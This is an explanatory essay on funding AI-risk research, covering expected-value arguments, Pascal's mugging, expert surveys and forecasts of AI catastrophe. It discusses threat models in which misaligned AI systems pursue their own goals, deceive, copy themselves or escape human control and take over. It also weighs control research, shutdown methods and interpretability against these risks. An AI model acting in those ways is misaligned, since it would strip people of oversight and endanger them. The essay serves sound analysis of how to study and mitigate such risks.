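*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The first part is never more than *v*, but the second can be enormous. The table shows the gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
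|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument from future generations therefore works only if a short dangerous period is followed by a very safe world. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but they rarely explain how this would make the world hundreds of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

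Thorstad sets aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Humanity may have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a superintelligence that people controlled might help them manage every other risk. This is a coherent reason to put loss of control first. But the gain would be astronomical only if that control lasted for thousands of years, and a research programme that got people safely through the first decade wouldn't ensure that.

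Even if risk does not fall in the future, *fv* is large. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk would be worth as much as a year of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad's objection greatly weakens the claim that nothing else could compare with preventing takeover, but it barely affects the argument from present lives.

### Pascal's mugging

One can also object to multiplying a huge value by a tiny probability at all. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to use magic to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days and his loss is one, so he hands over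 the wallet.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the chance that the whole story is true is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, but even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

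This version depends heavily on how many lives the future would contain. With Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century, that number would be about four billion, and the pint would be worth a few hours of one person's life.

Both Pascals are fanatical in a technical sense. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed good. In one of the paper's examples, a donor can either spend $2,000 on mosquito nets and certainly save a life, or fund research that has a tiny chance of one day creating infinitely many happy lives by running minds on an exotic form of matter. A fanatic funds the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

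Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive but thinks rejecting it is worse. He doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much good lives can add to the value of the world. How much a new life adds then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and so on how many good lives there have been. Before deciding which charity to support, they might have to find out how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt.

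*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows with a thought experiment why the problem is hard to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and slightly lowers the chance of getting it, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

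If she doesn't accept this result as a good bargain, she has only two options. She can refuse one of the trades, even though it would greatly increase the prize for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call making every trade recklessness. Or she can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. She would then have to give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas don't think any of the three answers is comfortable.

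In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton defends a form of timidity in which very small probabilities are treated as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people live only once, and that someone who keeps taking long shots will probably end up with nothing. Wilkinson replies that this argument is weaker for moral choices, because many people make them and some of their long shots will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that nearly everyone should prefer to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of decisions.

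These replies work best when the gambles are independent, but grants for research on takeover all depend on the same danger. If AI was never going to take over, none of them prevents a takeover, however many there are. A funder who wants her successes to make up for her failures would have to support work on unrelated problems too.

### Which probabilities are tiny

Monton's proposal needs a threshold, and Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three suggestions. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, because sensible people ignored that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton's own threshold is one in 2 quadrillion, although he thinks reasonable people can choose different ones.

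Takeover probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% are all far above the three thresholds. Even 0.1% is ten trillion times the chance Pascal gives Bostrom's mugger. The lowest estimate from critics of the takeover argument, one in 100,000 over ten years, is below Buffon's threshold but not Condorcet's. Monton's threshold would let him ignore Bostrom's mugger but not Balfour's, whose story is twice as probable as the threshold.

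Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. A 1% risk of extinction this century is about one in 88 million for an average hour. Someone who considered each hour separately could ignore every hour's risk, and so ignore the whole century's. Kosonen discusses a revised rule under which people ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes, provided that together they are unlikely enough. Extinction would usually still count under this rule, because some outcomes are better and others, such as lasting misery, are worse. But someone who follows the rule can end up paying for things she could have kept for free.

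The probability that a particular grant prevents a takeover is much smaller than the probability of takeover. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a $10 billion research programme would remove a tenth of the risk, that a $1 million grant would remove a proportional share of that tenth, and that takeover would kill everyone.

| Probability of takeover | Chance that the programme prevents it | Chance that the grant prevents it | Present lives the grant saves on average |
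|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

In every row, the grant's chance of making the difference is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, although it is far above Monton's. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument from tiny probabilities against work on existential risk. She responds with the example of an asteroid that many defence systems could try to hit. Each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth. EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging* likewise compares AI safety research to voting, which can be worthwhile even though one vote hardly ever decides an election.

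This answer is convincing if the programme as a whole would work. A voter knows that enough votes will elect her candidate, but nobody knows whether enough research would prevent a takeover. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low chances in the world from low credences that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. The grant's one chance in 10 million combines both. It is low partly because the grant is a small share of a large programme, which is no reason to ignore it. But it also depends on a guess that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and people who mistrust such figures have good reason to question that guess.

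The true figure could even be negative, because research on controlling AI systems may also make them more useful and so help companies build dangerous ones sooner. In Balfour's dialogue, the stranger warns Pascal that on the way to one shop he might crash into an envoy who is about to broker a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. He hopes the two risks cancel out but has no evidence about either. A funder can do better by asking what earlier research changed and whether companies used it to make their systems safer or only to sell them sooner. She needs those answers however large the possible loss is, because a larger loss increases the harm from a bad grant as much as the benefit from a good one.

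## The case for spreading research money across AI risks

A funder can agree that preventing an AI takeover deserves money without giving it most of her budget. Once researchers are working on the most promising questions, the next million dollars may do more good elsewhere, even on a smaller problem. People who favour spreading the money think this happens early. They argue that the evidence for other AI harms is better, that talk of extinction diverts attention from those harms, that some precautions are useful whatever the probability of takeover, and that safety research may achieve little or even backfire.

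### Harms with better evidence

People already use AI to commit fraud, spread false information and break into computers. Researchers can count the victims and check whether a defence worked, which nobody can do for a takeover.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

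Each expert rated only the risks she knew about. For each risk, she divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely she thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they took cost-effective precautions. In the first case, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows their average answers for six of the risks.

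| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

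AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to takeover, ranked outside the top five for average severity. False information ranked in the top five, although the experts thought it less likely to be catastrophic. This can happen because a risk that is almost sure to do moderate harm may have a higher average score than one that will probably do little harm but might do enormous harm.

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). If every expert had chosen three risks and the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice got only about twice that. A funder who wanted grants to reflect these concerns would have to support many kinds of work.

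But she should be careful about using the results as a ranking. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the figure US agencies use, then losing $100 billion is as bad as 10,000 deaths. The extinction of everyone now alive would be 800,000 times worse, yet both losses count as catastrophic here. The 17% therefore doesn't show how likely the experts thought extinction was, and it leaves out everything after 2030. The top risk also overlaps with takeover, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception and self-copying by misaligned systems.

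Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. They also didn't ask the experts which research would work. The experts expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by about 8 percentage points, similar to the cut they expected for the other large risks. This gives a funder no clear reason to favour one of these risks, but the experts may have had very different precautions in mind.

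Better evidence that a harm exists also doesn't by itself justify paying for more research on it. A city that knows which junction has the most accidents may need a roundabout more than another study. Similarly, for some present harms, money could do more good if spent on enforcing existing laws or compensating victims than on research, and a research funder could leave that spending to governments.

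### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks that talk of all-powerful AI distracts people from what companies are doing now. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, she and three co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual ones, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He regretted taking part in a survey that asked about human extinction, because he thinks people use such vague ideas as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

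Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every group were much more concerned about the present harms. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

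This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide up. But the participants had only read headlines, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey van Erven regretted, told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful.

The experiments also can't show what happens to grants. People can become more worried about two things at once, but a foundation has a limited budget. Suppose it gives $10 million to research on takeover. If it would otherwise have spent that money on research into biased hiring software, that research loses $10 million. If it would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, the loss falls on malaria prevention, and research on AI's present harms loses nothing. Finding out which is more common would require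 studying funders' decisions.

The little that is known about grants doesn't suggest that funding for other AI risks collapsed after warnings of extinction made headlines in 2023. In August, a few months after those warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Nobody knows whether the new grant would have been larger without the warnings. Money may not be the scarcest resource, since a doctoral student can write only one thesis and a parliament has time to debate only so many bills.

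### Precautions that help whatever the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to leave P(doom) figures out of policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. Because they might be wrong, they want governments to concentrate instead on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

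Their proposals include paying for more research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They would build early-warning systems and encourage software companies to use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. They would also strengthen institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Much of this should appeal to a funder who can't decide whether the probability of AI takeover is 1% or 20%. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, for example, can recover from an attack whether it comes from criminals, a hostile state or an AI system.

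The main objection is that resilience only helps if people can recover. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne note in *AI Safety* that people may be able to rebuild ruined infrastructure but can't bring back the dead. If humanity cannot recover from the first serious failure, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody will be able to learn from the accident reports.

Resilience can still make such a failure less likely, because good defences would make it harder for an AI system to use the skills on Irving's list, such as hacking and persuasion. How much harder depends on how far the system's abilities exceed the defenders'. Better passwords and better-informed officials might be decisive against a system only somewhat more capable than people, but they might achieve nothing against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

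Some resilience policies could also increase the risk of takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition between AI companies and open releases of AI models, partly so that defenders everywhere can use them. They acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 0.1% may accept that risk, but someone who puts it at 20% probably won't. But requiring accident reports makes sense to both.

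### Chalk for a climber who will fall

Safety research might also make matters worse by speeding up AI development. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that companies could sell. Safety research could also delay a failure until it would do more harm. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her falling, but it will help her get higher first. A fall now would break a few bones and a later one could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

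They argue that safety measures may do for AI what chalk does for the climber. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will fail seriously at some point. By this they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will, on average, be more powerful when it first fails.
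4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They add that getting closer to perfect safety requires more and more precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. They also argue that using AI for defence doesn't solve the problem. Even if defence and attack stay evenly matched on average, attack will sometimes be ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do.

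These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain in any particular period, so the argument depends on comparing expected harms. Suppose that without safety research, AI is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the research, it won't fail early, but it might fail later and kill a million. The research is worthwhile only if the chance of the later failure is below 1%. If the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, its chance must be below 1 in 800,000. So for safety research to be worthwhile, it might have to make the largest failures extremely rare, not just rarer.

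But this calculation assumes that the small failure would prevent the large one. A climber who breaks her ankle stops climbing, but an AI company whose product kills 10,000 people might pay compensation, fix that fault and go on building more powerful systems. The large failure could then happen anyway, and withholding the research would only have added a smaller disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do, and that a small disaster might lead people to protect themselves against a larger one. That might happen, but if the protection consists of more safety measures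 of the kind they compare to chalk, then by their own argument it would make the next disaster worse. An early disaster would help mainly if it persuaded people to stop making AI more powerful. Their argument is therefore a better reason to halt AI development than to withhold safety research while development continues.

The argument also doesn't favour research on present harms over research on takeover. A chatbot that makes fewer false statements, or hiring software that treats applicants fairly, is easier to sell and attracts more investment. If making AI more trustworthy lets it grow more powerful before it fails, research on present harms has that effect too.

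Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures can limit the harm from a failure as well as help prevent one. Handles fixed to the rock would help a climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so they might be a great idea. A reliable way to shut down an AI system is like a handle, because it can stop some failures and limit others. A method that only makes a system behave well in ordinary use is more like chalk, which helps her climb but doesn't slow her fall. A funder could reasonably ask applicants which of the two they are proposing, and what would happen if their method failed in a system much more powerful than today's.

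### Research that serves several risks

People on both sides would have reason to fund some of the same projects. Better security for an AI model's files can keep out thieves who want to use the model for cyberattacks, and might also keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with hacking, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model can reduce many risks at once.

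Interpretability research, which tries to work out how an AI system reaches its outputs, might also help with more than one risk. One expert in the study noted that doctors can't check or challenge an AI diagnosis they don't understand. Another worried that without interpretability nobody can tell whether a model is lying in pursuit of a goal. However, a tool good enough to explain a diagnosis might not catch a system that was trying to hide something.

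Research on how to reduce competitive pressure could have even wider effects. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of Saeri's co-authors, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." A company that fears losing a race may spend less time testing for both bias and dangerous goals. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he would fund careful assessments of each risk and benefit. He declined to take part in the survey that van Erven regretted. The assessments he proposes would be as useful to critics who think the danger of takeover is exaggerated as to people who fear it, because either group could be wrong.

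Shared projects can't address every risk. Saeri and colleagues think technical safeguards won't solve problems such as inequality and concentrated power, which need competition policy and labour protections. Research on whether a superintelligence would keep the goals its developers gave it does little to help someone who was turned down for a job by a biased program.

Even so, shared projects can change a funder's decision. In the earlier example, she chose between research on controlling AI and work on present harms. We can now add an interpretability project useful for both. The benefits are again invented.

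| Grant | Benefit if the danger is real | Benefit if it isn't | Expected benefit at 1% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Present harms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

The interpretability project is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability that the danger is real between about 6% and 13%. Unlike the earlier split grant, which was never the best choice, it funds work that counts towards both problems. A funder who puts the probability at 1% would prefer work on present harms, and one who puts it at 20% would prefer control research. Both would rank interpretability second, so it is the grant they could most easily agree to fund together.

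## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

A funder choosing among those three grants needs to know whether her own probability of AI takeover is nearer 1% or 20%, and she may look to experts for an answer. Several groups have surveyed experts, whose typical answers range from under 0.5% to 10%. But the groups asked different people about different events, so only part of that range reflects disagreement about AI.

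*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports what 2,778 AI researchers told the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and could earn money by changing one another's minds. The Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose ninth round of questions, in 2026, dealt with catastrophes. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question instead of requesting probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Field asked a smaller group how well they knew the arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Kauk put AI Impacts' question to AI systems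 in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, June to October 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 on existential risk in general | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3%, nuclear and biological experts 2%, general experts 4.75% |
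| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, a random part of the full sample | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
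| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | Do you agree that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks"? | 77% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 19 May to 10 June 2026 | AI experts on the panel | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity within five years? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | The same as in October 2023 | Median 10% |

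The 2023 answers are already out of date. Those researchers gave AI less than an even chance of being able to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, within ten years. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three. Still, the same researchers might not give a higher risk now. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%.

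### Who answered

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. Critics suspect that people who already worried about AI were more willing to respond. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid participants, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

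Even a small difference in willingness to take part could matter. In 2023, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and 42% gave less. If researchers with the higher estimates were 1.4 times as likely to take part as the rest, the invited researchers would be split about evenly, and their true median would be close to falling below 5%. If those with the higher estimates were twice as likely to take part, only 41% of all the researchers invited would put the chance at 5% or more.

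Grace's best evidence against a large selection bias is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject. Only about one in ten participants called it a particular interest. Selection may have moved the median by a few points, but it probably didn't raise it from almost zero to 5%.

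O'Donovan and colleagues have a larger sample, though not clearly a more representative one. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers in an online archive, and offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Their list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so it covers a broader group than AI Impacts' list of researchers who published at top venues.

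The 2022 tournament took far more effort to complete, since it lasted for months. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading danger, so recruitment may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Recruitment can have a much larger effect when the participants already work on the problem. When leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question in February 2026, their median answer was 25%.

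The gap in the tournament extended beyond AI. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. People with high estimates for AI also tended to have high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects how people judge catastrophes in general, which research on AI would not settle. Even so, the experts on nuclear and biological risks, whose careers don't depend on AI being dangerous, gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI, about five times the superforecasters' median for AI.

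Superforecasters' more recent answers suggest that they expect AI to become powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. In the panel's next round, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the general public. If superforecasters still think extinction is very unlikely, it is probably because they expect people to survive and respond to such disasters.

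Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, despite the financial incentives. The most and least worried forecasters gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range questions, so the Institute's later report on the tournament's accuracy could provide only limited evidence about which group was right.

### What they were asked

The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 3% and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put it at 5%, but they answered different questions. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. Grace accepts that literal extinction may be a small part of what the researchers had in mind, because some mentioned other risks in their comments. The two groups could therefore assign the same probability to extinction this century.

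AI Impacts also tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of its question to random groups. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for a third version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI. These medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than AI catastrophes in general. Each person saw only one version, so no individual's answers were inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

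But the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% also exaggerates a small change. Of the researchers who saw the general question, 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who saw the loss-of-control version. People like round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

The mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Kauk's reanalysis of the data found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. Suppose the funder in the earlier example adopted a figure from this survey. Her choice of grant would depend on which figure she used. She would fund work on present harms if she used the median of 5%, interpretability if she used the loss-of-control median of 10%, and control research if she used the mean of 16.2%.

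Changing the answer format can have a much greater effect than any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, after giving them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

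It isn't known whether experts would react the same way. An employee of the Institute, commenting on the announcement, thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. Another commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change the conclusions. Grace points out that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how rounding would produce 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many of them had no settled probability until asked, in which case both formats would partly create the answers. The lightning example may have lowered people's estimates as much as percentages raise them.

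The 2026 panel avoided one common source of confusion by specifying how fast AI would develop in each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
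| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about the risk of AI catastrophe could therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100, considers the two scenarios equally likely and ignores intermediate ones should put the risk at 6%. Someone who accepts the same medians but is 90% sure of rapid progress should put it at 9.2%. That person could check the forecast of rapid progress long before anyone knew whether a catastrophe would happen.

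Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first disasters. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith gave his fifth premise only 40% for a similar reason.

Even if progress is rapid, the median expert's 5% by 2050 is well below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of all humans by about 2036, even though the panel's event requires far fewer deaths and allows 14 more years for them. Hubinger is thus considerably more pessimistic than a typical expert on the panel. The panel may still consider AI a serious danger. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds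 of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%.

### What people mention without prompting

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of disaster at all. They think this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe the problem in their own way. Dietterich declined AI Impacts' invitation for a similar reason. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. That assumption can't explain the main result, however, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't include it and their medians were no lower.

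When the London team asked researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More researchers named hype about AI (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%). The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

This result shows what researchers worry about most, which is different from what they think could happen. A researcher could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still answer "misinformation", because she sees it every day. AI Impacts' survey contains evidence that many do. Of the 11 scenarios it asked about, false information caused the most concern, with 86% of participants saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals gain power and reduce people's role in decisions ranked near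 the bottom. The experts in the Delphi study put weapons and cyberattacks first.

The 3% also depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes reading thousands of answers and assigning each to up to three categories. Adding the 4.0% under "alignment and control" and the 1.0% under "disempowerment" means that up to 8.4% expressed a worry related to loss of control. Combining the answers that mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI gives a larger share, nearly a quarter. However the answers are grouped, takeover was a minority concern among these researchers in the summer of 2024, and it is wrong to say that the field as a whole is preoccupied with it.

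Two of AI Impacts' other questions may be more useful for setting a research budget than any of the probabilities. In 2023, 70% of participants thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this broadly, as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. AI Impacts also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would deliver exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, participants didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Together, these answers support spending more on safety, but not concentrating the money on loss of control.

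The researchers also disagreed about slowing down AI progress. In the same survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed.

### Do worried experts know more?

Some people who expect a takeover suspect that sceptical researchers have never encountered the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, two-thirds of them academics. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Carlsmith's starting point, that power helps with almost any goal. Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which is too low to fit these answers, but on either figure most of the experts knew little about it.

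The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They tended to see future AI as a tool that people could switch off, whereas the more worried experts expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The most worried, however, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

It is hard to tell from this whether learning the arguments makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to study them, and people who find them weak may stop reading. The sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship, and their opinions were far from everyone else's. Their average agreement that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.93 for academics. This small, unusual group could account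 for part of the link between knowledge and worry.

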